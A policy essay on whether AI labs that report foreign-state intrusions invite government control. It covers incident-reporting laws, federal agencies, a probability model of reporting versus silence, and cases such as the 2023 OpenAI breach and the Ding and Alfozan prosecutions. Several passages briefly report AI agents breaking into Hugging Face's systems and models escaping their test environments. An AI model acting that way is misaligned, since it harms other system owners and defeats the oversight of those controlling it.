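# The fear that reporting state intrusions will bring government control of AI labs

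## What the fear is, and who must be told of an intrusion today

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign governments want these companies' secrets, and a lab may one day find that a foreign government has got in by hacking its network, physically entering its offices, or using an insider. The lab then has to decide whether to tell its own government. One worry is that the lab would lose its independence if it did, because officials who learn how badly a company guards a strategic technology may conclude that they should guard it themselves. Some commentators would welcome government control. Most of the labs, and most of the debate, are in the United States.

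The fear is that, after a serious state intrusion, government control of an AI lab is more likely if the lab reports the intrusion than if it stays silent. Control that would have come either way is therefore not evidence for the fear. If the lab stays silent, officials may still learn of the intrusion from their own spies or a newspaper, and whatever they do next counts as an outcome of silence. The claim could be false and still matter, because a lab that believes it may keep quiet.

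"Control" covers four outcomes, ordered here roughly from mildest to most severe. A security mandate is a binding rule on how a lab must protect its systems, staff and premises, such as a requirement to keep its best models on machines with no internet connection. Classification means the government makes information secret and limits who may hold or publish it, which could bar some of a lab's own foreign researchers from reading about its new training method. Compelled access is a legal demand for information, models, services or entry, such as an order to hand an unreleased model to an intelligence agency for testing. Nationalization means the government takes ownership or direct command of a lab, for example through an act of Congress that transfers its shares to a federal department. The order doesn't hold in every case. A subpoena for one week of server logs is compelled access, but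 most labs would surely prefer it to a mandate to rebuild their data centers.

What the intruder took matters too. The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. But a state may also want algorithmic secrets, the unpublished research methods that make models cheaper or more capable, some of which an employee can remember. It may want the lab's plans for releases and chips, or staff data that helps a spy service choose whom to recruit or threaten.

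Reporting an intrusion means telling a government body, usually in confidence, whereas public disclosure means telling everyone, including customers and the intruder. A lab can do either without attribution, the often uncertain judgment of who was behind an intrusion.

### What the state laws require

Whether a lab must report an intrusion depends on the law, and the American laws that specifically address AI labs are state laws. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none has become law (Tam, Baker McKenzie, 2026). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026; text in New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed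 with SB 315, which has substantially the same core requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three require "frontier developers" to report a "critical safety incident". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The three differ on who must receive the report and how soon. The Illinois column below follows the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before signature.

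| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the lab has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
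| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 for safety frameworks; the reporting section has no date of its own |
| Who else may see it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline in each state drops to 24 hours, and the lab must report the incident to the appropriate authority, which may be the police.

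Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy the weights of an unreleased model, break nothing, and go unnoticed outside the lab. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, one of which is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Nobody was killed or injured in this theft, so that clause doesn't cover it.

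The clause on harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true doesn't cover a person stealing a model's weights either. One of its thresholds is a billion dollars of damage to, or loss of, property. SB 53 counts intangible property, and the weights of a leading model might well be worth that much. But the definition also requires a single incident in which a frontier model itself gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A break-in where an autonomous frontier model does the hacking comes closest to qualifying, but somebody would still have to show that copying the weights caused a billion dollars of loss even though the lab kept the original. In New York and Illinois, that loss couldn't include a fall in the value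 of the lab's own shares, because both states exclude lost equity value.

The remaining clauses do not cover a silent theft of weights that injures nobody. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the last clause concerns a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such a theft is therefore not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the lab has no duty under that act to report it. The same is true under the New York and Illinois laws. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the three laws and found the definitions identical, with three of the four categories requiring actual harm. They want legislators to make model theft reportable even when no harm has followed.

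Under this wording, if a lab discovers a theft in March and learns in November that somebody has used the stolen model to injure people, it has 15 days from the November discovery to report it. By then the report can do little to help anyone contain the theft. The theft clause covers only weights, so a state could steal the lab's algorithmic secrets, the rest of its research archive, its release plans and its personnel files without triggering the clause, whatever harm followed.

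When the duty does apply, the lab files a short report giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved the lab's internal use of a model. No state requires the lab to name the culprit, so a lab could comply with all three laws without mentioning a foreign government.

These reports are exempt from public-records requests, which protects the lab from newspapers and competitors, but officials can still share them within government. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. New York's office may consider those risks but doesn't have to. A lab that reports to California should therefore assume that the federal government can read the report, and the federal government holds most of the powers behind the four feared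 outcomes.

### Federal duties, present and pending

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could change who must be told of an intrusion, but it does not yet require anyone to report. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber-defense agency. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, received many complaints about its breadth and cost, and missed its own September 2026 target for the final version. It sent that version to the White House for review on October 1, and the rule was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

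Once it does, companies within its scope will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, a covered incident is one that "actually jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information on a system and is substantial, for example because it causes a large loss of confidentiality. It doesn't have to cause casualties. Copying a frontier model out of a lab is about as large a loss of confidentiality as a company can suffer, so the silent theft that the state laws miss would very probably count. Stolen research methods could count too, because the definition covers information in general.

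It won't be certain who the rule covers until CISA publishes the final text. The rule applies to sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure and leaves out most small businesses. AI is not one of the sixteen, but information technology is, and a large lab would most naturally be covered under that sector. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* warns that the agency may redraw the definition of a "covered entity" in response to industry and Congress.

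If the reporting requirement does end up covering the labs, a lab could not lawfully stay silent about a serious theft. The fear could then affect only how much the lab volunteers in answer to the optional questions in CISA's reports. For now the agency takes voluntary reports from private companies. On November 9 it put out a longer form that asks, among other things, whether an insider was involved and which known attack techniques the intruder used.

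Two older reporting duties already apply to some labs. Mondaq notes that cleared defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. A lab with military contracts may therefore have to report incidents on the systems those contracts cover, but these may not include the ones that store its commercial models. Publicly traded companies must file a public disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of determining that an incident is material to investors. This duty applies to a listed owner such as Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, but not to a privately held lab.

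### The European code

An American lab may have to report a theft to the European Union that it need not report to the US government. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, and companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, whose safety and security chapter covers the most serious risks. Signing the code is optional, and a provider may prove compliance by other suitable means (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but it cannot opt out of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to request information, gain access to models, and recall them, on August 2, 2026.

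The signatories' ninth commitment, to track and report serious incidents, requires much more than the American states do. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an indicator of how companies handle such reports, summarizes the requirements. Reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. The first is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and must set out the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and the corrective steps. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, or two if the model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP's *The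 EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A "serious cybersecurity breach" need not involve death or injury, and the theft of a lab's weights is a natural example. In a disputed case, the definition of a serious incident in the Act and the code would decide whether the lab had to report, so the duty is not certain. Still, the difference between the EU and California rules has already shown in practice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the incident fell below their reporting threshold. That incident involved a runaway test and no foreign state.

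Reports made to the EU can also reach Washington, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena present this sharing as a benefit to American security, but a lab that fears its own government would see it as a risk.

### What labs promise on their own

The labs' voluntary commitments cover part of what the law does not require. California's legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers already voluntarily published frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but that not all of them reported consistently. Tam describes a federal administration that mostly favors voluntary arrangements, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

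The three states then required large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish such a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It does not have to include a commitment to tell the government about a theft that has hurt nobody.

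If a lab includes that pledge in its framework anyway, the pledge is no longer merely voluntary. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Illinois sets the same maximum penalties. The lab must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so it cannot drop the pledge quietly. These rules give a cautious general counsel a reason to promise little or keep the promises vague.

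A lab's promise to "notify relevant authorities" may cover the theft of model weights but not of research secrets. It may apply only after the lab has confirmed the theft, or only when the lab itself judges the danger to be grave. A promise to tell the government when a new model reaches some dangerous capability does not oblige the lab to report an intrusion.

### How well documented the fear is

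Reporting a quiet theft of weights to an American government is now largely optional, apart from the duties of defense contractors and listed companies. This doesn't show that fear of government control is what keeps labs from reporting. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, come closest to making that claim. They write that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious events unless the law requires it, and that while reporting stays voluntary, those that offer information will draw more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. This is a mild form of the fear, because scrutiny falls far short of a security mandate, let alone nationalization. They are also predicting from outside the labs, and they don't describe how any lab made its decision.

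To encourage candid and early reporting, GovAI's brief recommends a trial of safe harbors, which are legal promises that officials will not use a report against the company that made it. The proposal makes sense only if companies would otherwise hold back. It doesn't show that they fear a government takeover, because a safe harbor would address a fear of fines and lawsuits at least as well.

A lab that kept quiet about a break-in because it feared government control is unlikely to say so publicly. An executive who gave officials that reason would draw the attention the company was trying to avoid. A lab may also keep quiet for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to lose customers, face lawsuits or look careless.

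Those explanations can be distinguished, at least in principle. Concerns about customers and embarrassment are reasons to avoid public disclosure, but they are much weaker reasons to avoid a confidential report exempt from public-records law. If a lab warned its big customers about a state intrusion but didn't tell officials, or passed up a confidential channel such as CISA's form when it had little else to lose by using it, that would be real evidence that it feared the government. Public silence by itself fits all of the explanations about equally well.

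## How a report could lead to government control

A confidential report doesn't put a lab under government control by itself. The lab first has to detect the intrusion, judge who was behind it, and choose an agency to tell. That agency may tell other agencies, officials may brief Congress, and someone may leak or announce the intrusion. Control follows only if someone with legal power over the lab decides to use it. The process can stop at any of these steps, but control doesn't require all of them. A president can act on a secret briefing without any press coverage, for example, so multiplying the probabilities of all seven steps would underestimate the chance of control.

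### Inside the lab

Often the chain never starts, because nobody at the company notices the intruder for months. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median time from an intruder's entry to its discovery was 14 days across all cases and 122 days in espionage cases. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, explains in *M-Trends 2026* that spies often hide in routers and similar devices that can't run standard monitoring software. Break-ins that used BRICKSTORM, a program hidden on such devices, lasted 393 days on average, while companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. A lab that finds an intruder after a year may have deleted the records of how the intruder got in and what it took. The lab would then have little to report, although Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to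 assume the worst and disclose that.

Missing logs also make attribution harder, and officials can be cautious about blaming a state even when they have a suspect. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* points out that he did not say a state was behind it.

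Both labs and officials who want to treat AI as a military asset can gain from blaming a theft on a foreign government. A lab looks less careless if a spy service robbed it than if a teenager did. The officials' argument for classified research or nationalization is much weaker without a foreign thief. The argument for a security mandate still holds, because poor security is a problem whoever the thief was.

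### Which agency hears first

The federal bodies that might take a report differ in how much they can help and how close they are to coercive power. The table draws mostly on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI that Clayton chairs, came after the guide, in October.

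| Recipient | What it does | How close it is to control |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Leads federal investigations of computer intrusions | Enforces criminal law, so it can go to court for evidence |
| CISA | Runs civilian cyber defense and takes voluntary reports | Will enforce the pending federal reporting rule |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Helps willing companies test their defenses, vet staff and harden data centers | Part of the Department of War |
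| Commerce Department's AI center (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with labs | Has no policing role, but Commerce also runs export controls |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and is building a reporting system for labs | Reports directly to the president and his chief of staff |

A lab that needs to expel a foreign intelligence service would get the most useful help from the FBI and the NSA, but they are also among the more alarming agencies to report to. The less alarming agencies can offer less help. According to Horizon, CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director, and Commerce's AI center evaluates models rather than hunting intruders.

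Labs care which part of government they deal with. After the White House put the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models instead. The think tank FDD (2026), discussing a federal program for pooling information about software vulnerabilities, lists antitrust trouble alongside the familiar worries about lawsuits and reputation.

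The process can end here if the agency that receives the report treats it as a routine case, helps the lab clean up and closes the case. But agencies are still competing to lead on AI security, and a serious intrusion strengthens the claim of whichever one hears about it first, which gives that agency a reason to escalate.

### From one agency to many

Reporting an intrusion to an agency that seems unlikely to seek control of a lab gives limited protection, because agencies share information with each other. Commerce's AI center chairs a task force whose members include the NSA and the Departments of War, Energy and Homeland Security. One of the task force's stated goals is to pass findings to partners in the national security community, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). The task force handles model testing, not break-ins, but an official who learned of a stolen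 model would already have contacts at those agencies.

The reporting system now being built would share reports widely by default. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is designing it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Michael leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Clayton. A lab that used the system would therefore be informing an intelligence chief, a military official and a consumer-protection regulator at once.

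The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to this kind of pooling, arguing that government clearinghouses for software flaws widen the state's view of companies' algorithms and weights. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) makes the more practical point that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which is useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. An FBI team with a live investigation, however, has good reason to limit who is told, since a careless briefing could tip off the intruder.

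A report could plausibly reach Congress next, where some members would welcome the evidence. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants strong AI laws, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. He thinks members of both parties would support making companies fix the problem of model weight theft before they train more powerful models. He is less sure that they would support mandatory incident reports to Congress. A confirmed theft by a foreign state would be the strongest argument for such a bill, but it would still need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a veto.

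News of an intrusion can also leak without going through any of these gatekeepers. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI consults for the US government, heard from national security officials and data center operators about an attack on a top American tech company's AI data center. The attackers stole intellectual property. The Harrises published the story without naming the company. Such a story helps officials who want tougher security, and it also helps the company's rivals if its name gets out.

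### The decision to use power

Finally, someone in government has to choose control over a milder response, such as advice, help with the clean-up, or criminal charges against the intruder. The Super Intelligence Force is well placed to recommend control. Its remit includes improving how the government uses its existing authorities to respond to AI breaches, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), and its recommendations are due in February 2027. Clayton has described the government as the "cop on the beat" and said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). However, the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan.

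Some people outside government would push for more. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the labs still operate like commercial tech companies when the country should treat them as strategic national assets. A documented theft would be his strongest evidence. California officials could act too. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Newsom released on November 18, after a series of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The recommendations would widen incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. If lawmakers adopt them, California will have a strong form of control over AI labs as well as receiving reports under SB 53.

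Politics is the main obstacle to this last step. The current administration prefers voluntary arrangements, the companies lobby hard, and the president has promised never to stifle AI, so he would have to explain why he had seized part of the industry.

### The comparison a lab faces

A lab that wants to avoid control can't judge a report in isolation, because silence carries its own risk. Four probabilities describe the choice:

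- r is the chance of control after the lab reports.
- d is the chance of control if the lab conceals the intrusion and the government discovers it.
- b is the chance of control if the government never learns of the intrusion.
- q is the chance that the government learns of a concealed intrusion anyway.

If the lab stays silent, the government finds out with probability q and doesn't with probability 1 − q. Silence lowers the risk of control only if

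q × d + (1 − q) × b < r

In an invented example, r is 10%, d is 30% and b is 4%. If q is 10%, silence gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%, which is lower than the 10% from reporting. If q is 40%, silence gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 4% = 14.4%, which is higher. The two options are equal when q is (r − b) ÷ (d − b), here 6 ÷ 26, or about 23%, and reporting is safer for the lab when q is above that.

The break-even point moves a lot when the inputs change, as these variations on the invented figures show.

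| Change | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| d rises from 30% to 50% | 13% |
| d falls from 30% to 15% | 55% |
| r falls from 10% to 6% | 8% |
| r rises from 10% to 20% | 62% |

If officials treat a lab that hid a theft no worse than one that reported it (d is no higher than r), silence always looks at least as good to the lab as reporting. A government that wants reports therefore has to keep d clearly above r.

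The size of r depends on what the intruder took, whether a state is the likely culprit, which agency hears first and how competently the lab responds. An early report can also lower r, because investigators have a better chance of containing the theft before it becomes a scandal. Official promises also affect r. Eric Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the Super Intelligence Force is encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action when AI-driven attacks overwhelm a company's defenses. That should make reporting such an attack less frightening, but it covers only enforcement, not classification or nationalization.

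Concealment raises d because it undermines the lab's best argument against control, that it can be trusted to look after its own technology. According to Stan, the task force's leaders warned AI companies in October that "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated", but they didn't say what they would do about it. Australia's response to a late report is weak evidence of what might follow. OpenAI told the Australian government in mid-September about a June incident that it had learned of in August. The government now plans to consider mandatory incident reporting for all AI companies, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. But the incident itself, which a runaway agent caused, may have mattered more than the delay. If the federal reporting rule takes effect and covers the labs, d should rise again, since hiding a serious theft would then be illegal.

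Growing political pressure for AI rules doesn't in itself weaken the case for silence. If unrelated events make an industry-wide rule more likely, r, d and b all rise together and the break-even q stays the same. The difference between the two options does shrink, so the lab has less to gain from choosing correctly. The theft itself could also raise b. If a rival country's models suddenly caught up, the US government might tighten its control of American labs without learning how they had done it.

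### How likely the government is to find out

Mandiant's figures give some idea of how often outsiders know about an intrusion. In its 2025 investigations, 52% of victims detected the first sign themselves, 34% heard about the intrusion from an outside party, and 14% heard from the attacker. A year earlier, 43% detected it themselves and 43% heard from an outside party.

Attackers who announce themselves mostly want a ransom, unlike spies. If those cases are excluded, outsiders knew first in 34 of every 86, or about 40%. The true share for espionage may be higher, because this average includes ransomware cases, in which outsiders gave the first warning only 15% of the time.

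That 40% doesn't estimate q, however, because it counts warnings from anyone other than the victim and the attacker, not just from intelligence agencies. Even the rate of warnings from agencies would understate q, since an agency might know of a theft and keep quiet to protect its source. More importantly, a lab can only conceal an intrusion it knows about, and it can't hide one from the FBI if the FBI was the one that reported it. The temptation to stay silent mostly arises in the 52% of cases where the victim found the intruder itself, and Mandiant's split doesn't show whether an outsider also knew in those cases.

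The record of AI incidents suggests a high q, but most of it concerns runaway models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies disclosed some of this year's breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. GovAI says breached companies and government evaluators also brought incidents to light. A model that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's systems that others can find, while a spy who copies weights leaves most of the traces inside the lab. For a quiet theft, q is therefore probably lower than this record suggests.

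American spies may still detect the theft through intelligence they gather abroad. Horizon explains that under a June 2026 presidential memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence leads the government's effort to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI, including adversaries' models. A stolen American model running in a foreign military lab would be among the targets.

News of a break-in could also come from the people who work on it, since any engineer, lawyer or outside investigator can talk. Labs are letting in more outsiders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to the labs, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It would be hard to hide a major theft from evaluators with that much access.

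The lab also has to keep the secret for years. If each month brings a 2% chance of discovery (again an invented number), the total chance is about 22% after one year and 38% after two. On the earlier figures, silence becomes the worse choice after a little over a year. A lab that thinks only about the first few weeks will badly underestimate q.

### Rules for everyone, and who goes first

A lab should fear a rule on the whole industry less than a measure against itself. If every large developer has to move its weights to isolated machines, the lab's costs go up and so do its competitors'. If an agency restricts only one company's models, its customers can switch to a rival the next day. In one such case, Horizon reports, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

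Some labs openly ask for shared rules. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would bind all the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model under the draft, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. This would limit what officials could do to any one firm, as one would expect if labs fear targeted measures more than shared rules.

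The break-even point is lower for a lab that minds only measures targeted at it. Suppose that 8 of the 10 points in r stand for industry-wide rules and 2 for measures against this lab alone. All 4 points in b are industry-wide, because officials who never hear of the intrusion have no reason to single the lab out. Officials who discover the concealment do have a reason, so assume that half of d, 15 points, is targeted. The lab then breaks even at 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%, instead of 23%.

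Shared rules affect labs unequally. Foreign competitors escape them, the fixed cost of a secure data center is a greater burden for a small lab than a large one, and the lab with the worst security has the most to rebuild. Some of the fear remains because of these differences.

When several labs suffer the same intrusion, each may wait for another to report it, because the first to report draws the scrutiny while the others still benefit from the warning. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each lab decides alone, and that one report would benefit each lab four times as much as it would harm the lab that makes it. With two labs, the standard solution is for each to stay quiet a quarter of the time, so there is about a 6% chance that neither reports. With five labs, each stays quiet about 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to about 18%.

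The first report can also lead other labs to stop waiting and report. Once officials know the intruder's methods, they will look for the same traces at other labs, so any intrusion a lab has kept quiet becomes much more likely to be discovered. A legal duty to report by the same deadline would have a similar effect, since no lab could gain by waiting for another to go first.

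## What followed when AI companies disclosed, or did not

The numbers in that comparison were invented, and the public record can replace few of them with real ones. The closest evidence is six episodes between 2022 and 2026. In three, an outsider or an employee gained access to a company's secrets. In the other three, a company disclosed that spies had misused its model or that its own agents had strayed onto someone else's systems. By early December 2026, none of the six had led to classification, nationalization or a binding security mandate for the company involved. This offers only limited reassurance to a lab deciding whether to report, because hardly any of the six involved a company reporting a state intrusion.

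### The breach OpenAI kept to itself

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole some of the discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April. It did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). The public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

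SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) reports OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the breach. OpenAI said the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It had also concluded that the hacker was a single person with no known association with a foreign government, so it did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

OpenAI's first reason, that no customer records were taken, has little to do with espionage. A foreign government would want to know how OpenAI built its models, and customer records don't contain that information. The second reason, that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, rests on OpenAI's own attribution. A company can seldom tell whether a lone hacker works for a spy service or plans to sell to one, and the FBI is much better placed to find out. If a lab calls the FBI only after finding a foreign link, the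 FBI never hears about the doubtful cases, where it could help most.

How much the hacker learned is still in dispute. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then the company's best model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Both accounts could be true. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub, so a channel open to all employees could have held valuable secrets.

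Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who later wrote a well-known essay predicting a government AI project, thought the company was an easy target for China. His 2023 memo on the subject was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the hack. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. The company told the Times that the memo had nothing to do with it, but SecurityWeek's writer thought it was the more likely cause. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety and security, from which he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster.

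Nothing in OpenAI's stated reasons for keeping quiet suggests that it feared the government, but a company with that fear would be unlikely to announce it. If OpenAI had warned its customers but not officials, that would have suggested a fear of officials in particular. It told neither, which embarrassment would explain just as well.

The OpenAI case is the only one of the six in which a lab knew of an intrusion, didn't report it and was later found out. No government control over OpenAI is known to have followed. In the earlier comparison, d is the chance of control after the government discovers a concealed intrusion, and it seems to have been low in 2024. That won't reassure anyone who wants labs to report. But the theft was over a year old when officials read about it, the hacker seemed to be a lone individual, and no law had required a report. A lab that hid a Chinese operation in 2026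 would be treated differently.

### Two insiders and the FBI

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the closest in the record to a proven theft for a foreign state. According to the indictment that the Justice Department published in March 2024, he began in May 2022 to copy material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers.

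Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, nineteen months after they began, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. It cut off his access, reviewed his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. The company said it then referred the case to law enforcement. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him that March, and a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

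The convictions included economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the government ordered the theft, so the verdict doesn't establish whether any Chinese official was directing Ding.

Google remained independent afterward, and the criminal process helps explain why. In a trade-secret prosecution, the company is the victim and supplies most of the evidence, so the government has an interest in keeping it cooperative. Officials can also show that they have dealt with the theft by convicting the thief, without intervening in the company.

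The second insider case is more recent and much less clear. On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found one in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into a USB port behind a television and hidden it in toilet paper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the device had been there since about September 28 and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which on October 9 arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He was charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty.

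OpenAI gave up a little autonomy by calling in the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, writes that the company and the FBI coordinated the timing of the dismissal of Alfozan, the accused employee, to avoid disrupting the investigation. OpenAI says it restricted his access in the meantime, yet on October 5 he allegedly got into the conference room again and looked behind the television for a device that was no longer there. A company acting alone might have dismissed him on the first day, but it would have had less chance of learning what he was doing. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

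Officials treated the case as a national security matter as soon as they announced it on October 13. In the Justice Department's release, Clayton said the case underscored the importance of the new Super Intelligence Force, and FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors then told the court that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture, that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and baby to fly out the day after his arrest. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch* (2026) adds that prosecutors described "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government". Alfozan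 had told the royal that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, which sounds more like planning a career move than working as a foreign agent inside the company, though he could have been doing both.

About a month later the prosecutors backed down, telling the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On November 24 the judge, who had earlier refused bail, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor presented new evidence against Alfozan, saying that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The trial is due to begin on January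 20, 2027. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) quotes a defense lawyer who looks forward to contesting the case.

This episode offers the best support in the record for one part of the fear. Officials used a company's report to argue for a larger government role before they knew whether a foreign state was involved, and the later retreat drew less attention than the arrest. Still, the government prosecuted the suspected spy OpenAI had reported, and a speech in favor of a task force falls far short of control of a lab.

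### Disclosures about models rather than spies

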